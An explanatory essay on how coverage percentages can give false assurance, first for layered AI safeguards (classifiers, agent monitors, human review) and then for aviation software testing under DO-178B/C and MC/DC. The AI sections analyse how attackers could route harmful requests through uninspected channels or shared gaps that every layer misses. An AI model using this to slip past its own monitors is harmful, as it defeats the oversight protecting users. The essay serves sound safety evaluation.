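# Partial coverage and false assurance in layered AI safeguards

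## What coverage means for tests and for AI safeguards

Companies that offer large AI models to the public use several safeguard layers. They train the model to refuse some requests, run separate classifiers on its inputs and outputs, monitor it when it works as an agent (taking actions with software tools instead of only answering), and have people review what the automated systems flag. Engineers call this arrangement defence in depth, meaning that an item that gets past one layer should meet another.

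Coverage is the share of a stated population that a test or safeguard reaches. Software testers have used the term for decades, usually for the share of a program's code that their tests execute. If tests execute 900 of a program's 1,000 statements, statement coverage is 90%. The most critical aircraft software must meet a stricter rule, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can by itself change the outcome. For an AI safeguard, the population might be user requests, images, customer accounts or the training runs inside a company. In either field, a figure near 100% can create false assurance, meaning confidence in safety that the evidence does not support, if the harm is in the part that nobody inspected.

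### The usual layers and what each one inspects

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a technical report from an association of AI developers, describes the protections that its members use or are researching. The ones that matter most here work as follows:

- Refusal training changes the model itself. Developers fine-tune it on examples of declined requests and reward the kinds of answer that human or AI raters prefer. The effect goes with the model wherever it runs, but it is only a tendency, and a user can sometimes defeat it by rephrasing.
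- Input and output classifiers, also called guard models, are separate models that read the user's request, the response, or both. Some are ordinary language models with an instruction to look for harmful content. Others have had training for this one job, which makes them cheaper per item and fast enough to stop a response while the main model is still producing it. Some guard models process text but not images or sound.
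- Linear probes are very small classifiers that read activations, the intermediate numbers inside a model as it generates an answer. They cost little to run and generally need retraining for each new model version.
- Static tools match fixed patterns, for example insecure constructions in code that the model has written. They give consistent verdicts and miss whatever no pattern describes.
- Monitors on agents read a longer record: the tool calls, the conversation so far and, where the developer has access to it, the chain of thought (text in which a model reasons before it acts).
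- Human reviewers mostly read what an automated layer has already flagged. They may handle ambiguous cases better than software does, but they are slow, and an item that no classifier flags may never get to them.

Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026), in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, sort guardrails by where they act, from training through to an agent's individual actions. They see a trade-off across the whole range, in which guardrails with broader coverage tend to have weaker enforcement. The list above fits this pattern fairly well. Refusal training applies wherever the model is used but guarantees nothing, while a filter that blocks outright can be strict, but only on the traffic connected to it. The same model can also have different layers for different customers. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers sometimes give verified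 users, such as medical or safety researchers, a version with fewer restrictions.

### Denominators, channels and gaps

The denominator of a coverage figure is the population it measures, and it determines what the figure leaves out. Suppose a service handles 10 million requests a day, 9.9 million of them text and 100,000 audio, and its classifier processes all of the text and none of the audio. Coverage is 99% for all requests, 100% for text, and zero for audio. All three figures are correct, but a reader who sees only the 99% cannot work out the other two.

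A channel is any route by which content or actions enter or leave an AI system, such as a chat box, the results a tool returns or a developer interface. Channels differ from modalities, which are kinds of content (text, image, audio or video). Text can come from a user's keyboard or from a web page that an agent has opened, and a filter on the chat box doesn't check text from the web page.

An exemption is something a safeguard does not inspect. It is declared if the developer's report on the safeguard mentions it, and silent otherwise. Declaring an exemption lets readers limit the developer's claim to what the safeguard does inspect, or ask which other layer handles the rest, though it does not by itself make anyone safer. A silent exemption may be unintentional. For example, a company may add a voice feature after its engineers designed the filter, and leave the old percentage in the documentation.

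A shared gap is an exemption common to several layers, so adding layers with the same exemption does not reduce the risk there. Layers can share a gap simply because they share an input. If an input classifier, an output classifier and a team of reviewers all work from the same text log, none of them will check a voice message that never enters the log, even though a diagram of the system would show three layers.

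### Receiving, classifying and acting

"The safeguard catches 95% of harmful requests" can conflate whether the safeguard receives a request, whether it classifies the request correctly, and whether anything happens as a result. For a single layer, the share of harmful requests stopped is the product of the rates at these three stages. If a classifier receives 99% of harmful requests and flags 95% of those, and staff or software act on 90% of the flags, the layer stops 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.90, or about 85%, of harmful requests. A developer could truthfully publish any of the three rates as a measure of how well the safeguard works.

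Laboratory tests mostly measure classification, because the experimenter gives every item to the layer. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested protections for AI agents on 1,119 labelled actions, 560 of which a gate should block. The protections were a set of 174 text-matching rules and four language models acting as judges. Every layer read every proposed action and returned a verdict, so the miss rates don't measure how many actions would never reach a gate in a real deployment.

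A safeguard can also receive an item and fail to classify it correctly. On two of Yang's three collections of actions, the rules missed about 6% of the cases they should have blocked. On the third, which involves cloud services, databases and similar infrastructure that the default rules do not target, they missed 46 of 87, or 53%. An engineer who checked only which actions reached the rule layer would have said that it covered all of them.

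What happens after a verdict can affect a layer's measured performance as much as the verdict itself. Yang's layers could answer "review", which passes the action to a human. One judge did so on 47 of the 560 cases. If those cases count as caught, the judge missed 1.4% of the dangerous actions; if they count as not stopped, it missed 9.8%. The choice reversed five of the study's conclusions, and each time the judge that deferred to humans looked better when deferrals counted as catches. The right count depends on whether there is a human reviewer downstream, and Yang had no data on that.

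The same difficulty turns up in company reporting. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, looks at systems that review the records of AI agents after the agents have acted. Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag staged attacks, but not how many of those flagged records survive later filters and reach a human. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) is more specific about this last step. The company aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its system surfacing a concern. When the system identifies a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the responsible teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On that schedule, about an hour could pass between the first sign of trouble and the pause,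 even if coverage and classification were perfect.

### The arithmetic of layers

The case for several layers is that if each layer misses some fraction of attacks and the layers fail independently, the fraction that gets past all of them is the product of those fractions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out this calculation and says that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth." Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give the two extremes for ten protections that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but in 10% of cases if they always fail in the same ones.

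Real systems fall somewhere between, and a small example shows how much a gap matters. Take two layers, each of which covers 99% of traffic and misses 5% of the harmful items it receives. These numbers are illustrative and describe no actual product. The calculation also assumes that

- harmful items are spread over channels in the same proportions as all other traffic;
- among items that both layers receive, a miss by one layer makes a miss by the other no more likely;
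- one flag from either layer is enough to stop an item, and somebody or something always acts on it.

| Gaps | Calculation | Harmful items that get through |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None, or ignored | 0.05 × 0.05 | 0.25% |
| 1% in each layer, independent of each other | (1 − 0.99 × 0.95)² | about 0.35% |
| The same 1% in both layers | 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0025 | about 1.25% |
| The same 1% in both layers, and an attacker can choose it | every attack goes through the gap | approaches 100% |

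Independent gaps do little damage, because the other layer will nearly always examine an item that one layer skips. With a shared gap, five times as many harmful items get through as with no gaps, and four-fifths of those are never examined by any layer. Improving the layers or adding another barely helps when the gap is shared. A third layer with the same exemption lowers the share that gets through from 1.25% to 1.01%, and perfect classifiers would lower it to exactly 1%. With independent gaps, a third layer would cut the share from 0.35% to about 0.02%.

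Engineers in other fields call this pattern common-cause failure. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on safety systems at the Large Hadron Collider, uses the same calculation for two barriers, adding the probability that a single cause defeats both to the product of their separate failure probabilities when it does not. When the separate probabilities are small, even a small probability of a common cause can make up most of the total. Reliability engineers often summarise the problem with the beta factor, the fraction of a component's failures that come from events disabling the whole redundant group. According to *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026), the beta factor is still the default model in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers safety-related electronic systems, and its value is typically around 1% to 10% for well-designed redundant equipment.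 In the example above, each layer lets through 5.95% of harmful items, including one percentage point from the shared exemption, so the beta factor is about 17% even though a summary would report 99% coverage.

The assumption that misses are independent also needs checking, and for some pairs of layers it is wrong. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact expression for two layers that examine the same input. If they miss fractions p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, both miss

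p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Multiplying two layers' miss rates gives their joint miss rate only when their misses are uncorrelated (ρ = 0). In Yang's data, two language-model judges each missed 10.5% of dangerous actions, so with uncorrelated misses they would both have missed 1.1%, but they both missed 5.2%. The rule layer and one judge both missed 1.3%, close to the predicted 1.4%. Part of the judges' overlap may come from actions that are hard for any judge, but Yang could not determine how much. Pairing judges from different vendors did little to reduce their shared misses.

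Yang's median correlation for pairs of judges was 0.43, counting referrals to a human as misses. With that correlation and no coverage gaps, the 0.25% in the worked example becomes about 2.3%, which is worse than the result with the shared exemption. Correlated misses can therefore matter more than gaps in coverage. Ordinary testing does not reveal an exemption, though. Running both layers on the same labelled items reveals correlated misses, but it reveals a shared gap only if the test set includes the exempt channel and the items reach the layers through the real system.

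### Accidents and attackers

The last row of the table drops the assumption that harmful items are spread like ordinary traffic. If a fraction *a* of harmful items arrives through the shared gap, the fraction of harmful items that gets through is *a* + (1 − *a*) × 0.0025. At *a* = 1% this is 1.25%, as before. At 10% it is 10.2%, and at 50% it is just over 50%. The layers are the same in each case, and coverage of total traffic may still be 99%, since harmful items are usually a tiny part of it.

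The percentage of traffic that safeguards cover is a reasonable first estimate of how well they protect against accidents, because people using a product normally will mostly come across harmful answers in the most heavily used channels. Even this estimate can fail, for instance if people in distress prefer speaking to typing. The percentage is less reliable for deliberate misuse, because someone who wants a harmful answer has every reason to look for a channel that isn't checked.

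Security engineers have long worked with this distinction. Anderson and Needham's *Programming Satan's Computer* contrasts the usual engineering problem, a computer that fails by bad luck, with a network under an opponent's control, which gives wrong answers "at the most inconvenient possible moment." One of its examples is a prepayment electricity meter. Customers bought a token at a shop and used it to load units into the meter at home. The designers protected the value stored in the token but not the tariff code, so people could make tokens that set the price at a fraction of a cent per kilowatt hour and kept a meter running almost forever, however strongly the value was protected.

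"Approaches 100%" needs qualification. The attacker has to find the gap, which may take time or leave traces, and fit the request into the exempt channel. Refusal training may also work in that channel even if both classifiers are absent. How much it helps has to be measured for each channel, and a refusal rate measured on text is weak evidence about audio.

Deliberate use also changes which gaps matter. If two layers have exemptions that never overlap, an attacker who uses one layer's gap still has to pass the other, which misses only 5%. Twenty independent attempts would still give about a 64% chance of at least one success, so this offers little protection without limits on retries. If the exemptions are merely independent, they overlap on about one item in 10,000. That overlap is negligible for accidents, but it is as useful as a large shared gap to an attacker who can find it. Yang therefore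 warns deployers not to treat near-independence on a fixed set of actions as protection against someone targeting the cases that every layer misses. Alotaibi and Ahmed, who did test with attackers that adapt to the defences, found that in every comparison precise enough to tell, combining results from layers tested separately underestimated how much got past the assembled system.

For misuse, the lowest coverage on any channel an outsider can use is much more informative than the average over all traffic. A service with 99% coverage overall but none on audio is more vulnerable to a determined attacker than one with 90% coverage on every channel, provided that the uninspected 10% is random and the attacker cannot predict it.

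The following cases come from aerospace, software testing and AI. Each has a public record detailed enough to compare what a check covered with what people thought it showed. Requiring such a record favours problems that somebody investigated or measured, so the cases can show how such gaps arise but not how common they are.

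## The coverage rule for aircraft software

Civil aviation has a formal rule about test coverage. Since 1992, companies seeking approval for airborne software have mostly followed DO-178B, a standard from the American industry body RTCA, or its European equivalent, ED-12B. A revision, DO-178C, keeps the approach and clarifies points that users had interpreted differently. Regulators such as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accept compliance with the standard as one way to get approval, but not the only way.

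### Levels and criteria

Engineers first assess the whole system, such as flight control, then assign its software a level based on the worst effect a failure could have. The level determines how thoroughly tests must cover the requirements and the code. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001), a guide by engineers from NASA, the FAA, Boeing and Rockwell Collins, lists the objectives for each level.

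| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Requirements that tests must cover | Code structure that tests must cover |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Catastrophic | High-level and low-level | Statements, decisions and MC/DC |
| B | Hazardous | High-level and low-level | Statements and decisions |
| C | Major | High-level and low-level | Statements |
| D | Minor | High-level | None |

High-level requirements describe what the software must do, and low-level ones are detailed enough for a programmer to write code from. There are no coverage objectives for the fifth level, E, which is for software that cannot affect safety.

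Statement coverage is the weakest of the three structural criteria. The tutorial illustrates this with two lines of code. The first line divides z by x if x > 1 and y = 0. The second adds 1 to z if z = 2 or y > 1. One test, with x = 2, y = 0 and z = 4, executes every statement, so statement coverage is 100%. But if the programmer had typed "or" instead of "and" in the first line, the test would give the same answer, so it wouldn't reveal the mistake.

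Decision coverage requires each decision to come out true at least once and false at least once. For the decision "A or B", the tests TF and FF (the values of A and B, in order) achieve this. Since B is false in both, code that checked only A would also pass.

MC/DC closes that hole. In the standard's vocabulary, a condition is a true-or-false expression with no logical operators in it, and a decision is one or more conditions joined by operators such as "and" and "or". MC/DC requires tests to show that

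- the program runs through every entry and exit point;
- every decision takes both outcomes;
- every condition takes both values;
- each condition can by itself change the outcome of its decision.

To show that a condition independently affects the outcome, engineers traditionally use a pair of tests in which only that condition and the outcome change. For "A or B", the tests TF, FT and FF are enough.

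Testing every combination of values takes 2ⁿ tests for n independent conditions, while MC/DC generally takes a minimum of n + 1. For 36 conditions, the MC/DC minimum is 37 tests. Testing every combination would take about 69 billion, or nearly 22 years at 100 tests a second. Decisions that large are rare. John Chilenski of Boeing, who co-wrote the tutorial, counted 20,256 logical expressions in five level A units from two airplane models, and two of the expressions had 36 conditions or more.

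In the same count, 81% of the expressions had a single condition. For those, MC/DC adds no requirement beyond decision coverage, so an overall percentage would mostly reflect easy cases. Tests could cover 95% of the expressions and still miss two-thirds of the 1,503 that had three or more conditions. The standard avoids this problem at level A by requiring coverage of every expression.

### Tests come from requirements

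Under DO-178B and DO-178C, testers write tests from the requirements and check that every requirement has one. They then measure which parts of the code those tests exercised, to check how thorough the tests are. Hayhurst and colleagues object to the phrase "MC/DC testing" because it makes this coverage measure sound like a method of testing.

The order matters because a tester who starts from the code tends to take the code's own output as the right answer. Suppose a valve should close at 80 degrees but the code closes it at 90. Someone who reads the code and writes a test to reach that line may well record 90 as the expected result. The test will then pass and the line will count as covered, but the error will remain. Tests written from the code also can't reveal a requirement that nobody implemented.

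RTCA's guidance on DO-178B already ruled out tests of this kind for meeting the coverage objectives. Pothon (2012), in *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B*, notes that the revised standard states this in its main text. Only tests based on requirements, including robustness tests that feed the software abnormal inputs, count towards structural coverage.

According to the tutorial, measuring code coverage is necessary even when every requirement has a test, because the tester often can't know what structure the programmer chose. A programmer could implement a requirement to detect a red stop light as "red light on", which has one condition and needs two tests, or as "green light off and yellow light off", which has two conditions and needs three. The code may also contain behaviour that no requirement mentions, and tests written from the requirements may never trigger it. RTCA's guidance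 therefore treats requirements coverage as evidence that the intended functions work and structural coverage as evidence that there are no unintended ones.

### A worked example and its limit

Consider a warning light that should come on if an engine is running (A) and its oil pressure is low (B), or if a fire detector has tripped (C). The requirement is (A and B) or C. With three conditions there are eight combinations of values. Comar, Guitton and colleagues, in *Formalization and Comparison of MCDC and Object Branch Coverage Criteria*, show that four of them achieve MC/DC:

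- TTF and FTF differ only in A, and the light goes from on to off.
- TTF and TFF differ only in B, and the light again goes from on to off.
- TFT and TFF differ only in C, with the same effect.

If the programmer misplaces the brackets and writes A and (B or C), the fire detector works only while the engine is running.

| A, B, C | Required: (A and B) or C | Faulty code: A and (B or C) | Among the four tests? |
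| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TTT | True | True | No |
| TTF | True | True | Yes |
| TFT | True | True | Yes |
| TFF | False | False | Yes |
| FTT | True | **False** | No |
| FTF | False | False | Yes |
| FFT | True | **False** | No |
| FFF | False | False | No |

The faulty code passes all four tests. It also reaches 100% MC/DC, because the same three pairs show that each condition can change the outcome of the faulty decision. The code is wrong only for FTT and FFT, where a fire breaks out with the engine off. *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, by Hayhurst and Veerhusen, presents this example with the correct and faulty versions swapped, and it works equally well that way.

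Whether the team catches the mistake depends on which tests it chose, and the coverage figure doesn't record that choice. If each pair may differ in only one condition, exactly two sets of four tests achieve MC/DC for the requirement. The other set replaces TFT with FTT, and the faulty code fails that test because the light stays off when it should come on. With that set, coverage of the faulty code would also fall short, since no pair of tests shows C changing the outcome.

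Hayhurst and Veerhusen went through other simple mistakes in the same way. Tests that achieve MC/DC for the requirement will generally expose a wrong operator, such as "or" for "and", though "exclusive or" needs some extra care. They are also good at exposing a wrong variable. If the requirement is "A and B" and the code has "A and C", there are eight possible sets of three tests, counting the different values C might have. In six, the code gives a wrong answer. In the seventh, the answers are right but the tests don't fully cover the code, which should lead the team to the error. The eighth misses the error because B and C have the same value in every test. Hayhurst and Veerhusen found no clear pattern for misplaced brackets. Their analysis covers single mistakes in short expressions, so it shows which kinds of error can go undetected but not how often they do in real programs.

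### Explaining every gap

When the tests leave some code uncovered, the team has to find out why. DO-178B recognises four explanations, and each calls for a different response:

- The code implements a requirement, but the tests for that requirement are inadequate. The team adds a test, which it writes from the requirement.
- The code does something necessary that the requirements leave out or describe badly. The team corrects the requirements and tests against the new version.
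- The code is dead: it is there by mistake, and nothing can make it run. The team removes it.
- The team has deactivated the code. It is there on purpose, but it should not run in this configuration, perhaps because it serves equipment that only some aircraft have. The team must show that nothing can switch it on by accident.

DO-178C tightened the rules for the last two. It introduced the broader term "extraneous code", which includes dead code and code that got in by mistake but might run. According to Pothon, a team may leave such code in the source files only if it shows that the code is absent from the program installed on the aircraft and has procedures to keep it out of future releases. The team must identify deactivated code during planning, trace it to requirements, and design a mechanism that keeps it from being activated. The team therefore can't wait for the coverage results and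 then label any leftover code as deactivated.

NASA uses the same four explanations for coverage gaps in its own software. *SWE-189*, an entry in NASA's software engineering handbook, makes the project manager responsible for acting on each gap and calls for a review of the reasons at major project milestones. A separate assurance team assesses the risk of leaving the code untested. NASA is somewhat more lenient than DO-178C about extraneous code. A project may sometimes leave such code in place and untested, though the manager may want to make sure it never runs accidentally.

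A coverage percentage alone doesn't show how serious the gaps in testing are. Suppose two programs each have 1,000 statements, 20 of which no test has executed. In the first, those 20 statements read a sensor that the aircraft doesn't have, and a hardware setting blocks them. In the second, they handle the failure of a sensor that the aircraft does have. Both programs have 98% statement coverage, and only someone who looks at the 20 statements will know that the second has a serious gap.

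Deactivated code is a declared exemption, but the standard also requires the team to produce evidence that the code will stay inactive. A comparable rule for an AI service whose classifiers skip audio would require the developer either to show that no audio can reach the model or to add a safeguard that covers audio.

Investigating a coverage gap can also reveal errors that the tests missed. The tutorial by Hayhurst and colleagues gives an example in which the requirement is A and (B xor C), where "xor" means that exactly one of the two is true. The programmer types B for A, so the code reads B and (B xor C). Four tests written from the requirement all give the expected results, and they would achieve MC/DC if the code were correct. They don't achieve it on the faulty code, because whenever B is false the "and" makes the result false regardless of the "xor". An engineer who goes back to the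 requirement to write the missing test should then notice that the code omits A.

This depends on people doing the investigation honestly and well. An engineer under deadline pressure could write a requirement to match whatever the uncovered code does, and the gap would appear resolved. The standard makes this harder, but not impossible, by requiring teams to send any requirements they add during development, with reasons for each, to the people who assess the safety of the whole system.

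### How the measurement can hide a gap

Even a 100% coverage result depends on what the measuring tool counted. The same tutorial warns that some coverage tools can monitor only a limited number of conditions in one expression. A tool with a limit of 32, for example, might ignore a longer expression or monitor only part of it. It would not fully measure the two longest expressions in Chilenski's count, which are also among the hardest to check by eye. Unless the tool's documentation mentions the limit, users may not know that some conditions went unmeasured. The tutorial advises teams to find out about such limits before relying on a tool and to analyse the oversized expressions by hand.

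The coverage figure also depends on how the programmer writes the logic. For example, the tests TFT, FTF and FFT (the values of B, C and D in order) do not achieve MC/DC for the decision "(B or C) and D". No pair of them shows the effect of C, because D is false in the only test where C is true. If the programmer instead computes A as "B or C" and then the result as "A and D", the program behaves exactly as before, but the same three tests now achieve 100% MC/DC for each decision.

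Some developers went further and argued that operations on packed bits are arithmetic, so MC/DC doesn't apply to them. Hayhurst and colleagues reply that a company could then adopt a coding rule that packed all its true-or-false values into bits, which would leave nothing for MC/DC to measure.

Testers can also choose whether to measure coverage on the source code that people write or on the object code that a compiler produces from it. One source statement can become several machine instructions, some of them with branches that the source doesn't show. The tutorial cites an estimate by the testing author Boris Beizer that tests covering every source statement might cover 75% or less of the object code. Full coverage of the object code doesn't guarantee full coverage of the source either. Comar and colleagues proved that, even in programs with restricted forms of "and" and "or", tests can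 take every branch in the object code both ways without achieving MC/DC. One of their counterexamples is the bracketed decision above, (A and B) or C, for which three tests can take every branch.

For level A software, the standard addresses part of this problem by requiring extra verification of any machine code that the team can't trace to the source code. DO-178B mentioned this requirement in its text but left it out of its table of objectives, and Pothon reports that users often misunderstood it. DO-178C makes it a separate objective.

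### Code that is not there

None of these refinements helps with missing code, because structural coverage is a percentage of the code that exists. If a program has 1,000 statements but needs another 50 to handle a sensor failure, tests that execute all 1,000 still give 100% coverage. If tests cover only 900 of the 1,000, deleting the other 100 raises coverage to 100%, whether or not the aircraft needed them.

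Chilenski and Kurtz (2007), in *Object-Oriented Technology Verification Phase 3 Report*, a Boeing study for the FAA, picture the requirements and the code as two overlapping areas. In the overlap, the code implements a requirement, correctly or incorrectly. The requirements outside the overlap are functions that nobody implemented. Checking that every requirement has a passing test will generally find these, but measuring code coverage generally will not. The code outside the overlap performs functions that nobody asked for, which code coverage will generally find and the requirements check generally will not. This is the strongest reason for the standard to require both measures. One is a fraction of the requirements and the other is a fraction of the code, so each leaves out something the other counts.

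Coverage of the requirements and coverage of the code can both be 100% even when a function is missing from both. Engineers have to find such omissions by studying what the aircraft needs and what could go wrong. Similarly, an AI developer who measures a safeguard's coverage over logged requests can get 100% even if the safeguard misses requests that arrive by an unlogged route.

### What developers thought of the rule

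By the late 1990s many companies were complaining to the FAA that approving software took too long and cost too much, and they often blamed MC/DC. The agency commissioned an independent team to investigate. *Streamlining Software Aspects of Certification* (Hayhurst, Dorsey and colleagues, 1999) reports the team's survey, which had more than 200 questions and drew 300 replies from developers, aircraft manufacturers and the engineers whom the FAA designates to help approve software. No public list of such people exists, so the sample was not random, and the team found companies through workshop attendance, RTCA membership and FAA lists. About 60% of the respondents had worked on level A software, and only they answered the questions about MC/DC.

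Of those who answered, 55.5% called the requirement moderately difficult and 23% called it extremely difficult. About 74% said its cost was substantial or nearly prohibitive, although only 7% chose "nearly prohibitive". Opinions of its value were evenly split, with 47.5% finding it somewhat or extremely valuable and 50% finding it of marginal or no value. If the standard stopped requiring MC/DC, 24% expected their companies to spend as much or almost as much on it as before, and 71% expected them to spend substantially less or nothing.

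Cost alone doesn't explain this reluctance. In the same survey, 55% said traceability (tracking each requirement through to the code and tests) had a substantial cost, but 87% valued it and nearly two-thirds expected to do as much or almost as much of it without the rule. Developers apparently found traceability more useful for their own work.

Asked how often MC/DC finds errors, 12% of respondents said never, 59% rarely, 25% occasionally and 4% frequently. Of the 116 people who had found errors with it, 21 reported safety-critical ones. The team noted that this contradicted a common belief in the industry, though it could not tell whether the 21 people were describing separate discoveries. One respondent wrote that the errors were rare but the hardest to find. A couple of others thought that other kinds of structural testing would have found the same errors.

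Some of the effort may have gone into doing MC/DC badly. About a third of the respondents said they carried out structural coverage independently of their requirements-based tests, although the standard uses structural coverage to check those tests. Another 13 said they had not performed it on either source or object code, even though all respondents were supposed to have worked on software that needed it. The team recommended a tutorial, and Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues provided one in their 2001 guide.

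Defenders of the rule reply that it should not be judged by how many errors it finds, because MC/DC is mainly a way to decide when testing is thorough enough. The tutorial argues that there is no objective measure of software quality, that the statistical methods engineers use for physical parts do not carry over to software, and that testing every input is impossible. That leaves structural coverage as one of the few stopping rules available, and a team that has tested well should expect it to reveal little. The rule may also help before any tests are run. One survey respondent said that knowing about the requirement in advance had a significant, positive influence on the design.

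This is a reasonable defence, but it makes the rule hard to evaluate. If the analysis finds few errors, the tests may have been good or the check may be weak, and the survey is consistent with both explanations. The defence is most convincing for the duty to explain every gap, which gives a reviewer specific code and reasons to examine. It is less convincing for MC/DC over a less demanding criterion such as decision coverage, because a team could explain its gaps just as carefully under either. Choosing between criteria requires measurements of how many faults each one exposes, such as those from a study of the HETE-2 satellite's software.

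## Experiments on whether coverage finds faults

The companies that complained about MC/DC had published no data on it, so Dupuy and Leveson (2000), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the MCDC Coverage Criterion*, tested whether the extra tests it requires would find errors that functional tests, written from the specification, had missed. They used the attitude control software for HETE-2, a small satellite that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built for NASA to observe gamma-ray bursts. The software, about 6,000 lines of C, kept the satellite stable and pointing the right way, and a failure could have ended the mission.

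They first ran functional tests in a simulator for each of the software's ten modes. These found several errors, including a threshold that was a thousand times too large. Coverage tools then showed which code the functional tests had not covered to the MC/DC level. Most of it handled abnormal conditions, such as a failed magnetometer, corrupted sensor data, a clock that jumps backwards or an impossible voltage reading. The simulations had never produced these conditions, and the specification did not mention some of the checks for them.

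Most of the additional tests showed that the software was correct, but the coverage work also turned up errors:

- Programmers had changed the record of whether the solar paddles were open from a single 0 or 1 to four bits, one per paddle. Parts of the code still checked whether the value was 1. With all four paddles open it was 15, so the software used the wrong figures for how the satellite resists rotation. The right and wrong figures were so similar that the functional tests had shown nothing odd.
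- When one sun sensor reported an error, the software discarded the data from all of them. That was reasonable for a brief interruption but not for a sensor that had failed permanently.
- An invalid choice of magnetometer crashed the program.

Measuring coverage and designing the additional tests took about 40% of the total testing time. Dupuy and Leveson concluded that this was worthwhile and that a weaker criterion would not have been enough. Their evidence for the second conclusion is thin. Only 11% of the software's decisions had more than one condition, so MC/DC rarely required more than decision coverage. One problem was found only because of MC/DC, and they judged that it would have done no damage. Decision coverage would have found the much more important paddle error, though they point out that this was luck, because it depended on the expression containing "or" instead of "and".

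The study also had no comparison group. A team that spent the same 40% of its time simulating sensor failures might have found the sun sensor problem without a coverage tool. Dupuy and Leveson call their study one data point. Coverage gaps did lead the engineers to real omissions in their tests, and every test they added concerned an important feature of the software.

### Tests generated only to reach coverage

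Dupuy and Leveson used coverage to look for gaps in existing tests. Software tools can instead generate tests directly from the code until coverage is complete. Gay, Staats and colleagues, in *The Risks of Coverage-Directed Test Case Generation*, expect some developers to do this to save money, even though experts advise applying coverage after the tests are written. They also point out that earlier studies of MC/DC, including the one on HETE-2, had not compared it with random testing, so they couldn't show whether the criterion leads to better tests or just more of them.

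The researchers ran that comparison on seven systems: four avionics systems from the manufacturer Rockwell Collins, a NASA model of a space shuttle docking with the International Space Station, and two parts of a drug infusion pump. They measured fault detection (how many errors the tests reveal) with mutation testing. In this method, the experimenter puts one small error in a copy of the program, such as "or" in place of "and", and runs the tests on that copy, which is called a mutant. The tests catch the mutant if at least one of them fails. The mutation score is the share of mutants caught.

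Gay and colleagues made 250 mutants of each system. They used a tool to generate tests that reached the highest coverage possible, then removed redundant tests. For each reduced set, they drew a random set of tests with the same total length. The table gives the median mutation scores for MC/DC when the tests check only the system's outputs, as is usual.

| System | Tests generated for MC/DC | Random tests of equal size |
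| --- | --- | --- |
| Flight guidance, lateral | 79.8% | 93.4% |
| Flight guidance, vertical | 59.3% | 78.2% |
| Cockpit display manager, part 1 | 18.6% | 36.0% |
| Cockpit display manager, part 2 | 79.8% | 86.0% |
| Shuttle docking | 23.3% | 2.0% |
| Infusion pump, prescriptions | 31.6% | 11.3% |
| Infusion pump, alarms | 40.5% | 14.6% |

Random tests caught more mutants than tests generated for coverage on all four avionics systems, and also did so when the target was decision coverage or condition coverage (each condition takes both values). Across these twelve comparisons, the tests generated for coverage caught between 2.6% and 59.2% fewer mutants. On the other three systems, the tests generated for coverage did much better than random tests, because large parts of those programs run only after a specific sequence of events that random inputs rarely produce. They still missed most of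 the mutants in those systems.

The generated tests did little beyond satisfying the criterion. They were usually short and left most inputs at their default values. A condition could change the outcome of its decision, as MC/DC requires, without affecting any output, because a later calculation masked the change. When the tests checked every internal variable as well as the outputs, the score for the first part of the display manager rose from 18.6% to 88.6%. Few teams could do this in practice, because someone has to work out the correct value of each variable.

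A stricter criterion, observable MC/DC, requires the effect of each condition to reach something the tests check. Tests generated for it that checked only outputs caught 90.5% of the mutants in the same part of the display manager. Much of this improvement probably came from more tests, since the score for random test sets of the same size also rose, from 36.0% to 83.5%.

The two infusion pump programs also had real faults, seven in one and three in the other. In the prescription program, 1.8% of the tests generated for MC/DC failed, compared with 27.3% of the random tests. All the faults were in the same version of the program, so these percentages count failing tests rather than faults found. Many of the faults were omissions, which code coverage generally can't reveal. For example, the program had no way to handle a request to start an infusion that arrived together with a request to cancel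 it.

Coverage worked better for choosing among existing tests. Gay and colleagues took 1,000 random tests and kept only those that added coverage. For MC/DC on the avionics systems, the remaining tests caught 1.2% to 6.8% more mutants than random sets of equal size. The gain is small, and for one of the four systems it could be chance, but it supports the aviation standard's approach of writing tests first and measuring coverage afterwards.

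### Making the code easier to cover

Splitting a decision into simpler ones can make MC/DC easier to reach, as the example of "(B or C) and D" showed. In *The Effect of Program and Model Structure on the Effectiveness of MC/DC*, Gay, Rajan and colleagues (2016) measured how much difference this makes, using the same four avionics systems.

The researchers made two versions of each system that always gave the same outputs. In the simple version, every intermediate result had its own variable and a short expression to calculate it. For the complex version, they substituted most of these expressions into one another, which reduced 576 expressions to 28 in the largest system. They then generated tests that reached all the achievable MC/DC on each version and measured how many of that version's mutants the tests caught, again checking only outputs.

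| System | Tests needed: simple, complex | Mutants caught: simple, complex | MC/DC that the simple version's tests reach on the complex version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Display manager, part 1 | 27, 450 | 1.5%, 67.8% | 13% |
| Display manager, part 2 | 69, 250 | 85.0%, 88.8% | 53% |
| Flight guidance, vertical | 68, 334 | 51.2%, 85.6% | 32% |
| Flight guidance, lateral | 28, 63 | 61.0%, 74.9% | 68% |

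In the first row, 27 tests achieve full MC/DC but catch only 1.5% of the mutants. A developer could report the same 100% coverage for tests that catch 67.8%. Having more tests presumably accounts for some of the difference, but the number of tests doesn't predict the gain very well. In the second row, more than tripling the number of tests raised the score by less than four percentage points.

When the tests checked all internal variables, the simple version's tests did slightly better because that version has many more variables to check. Again, checking them all would rarely be practical.

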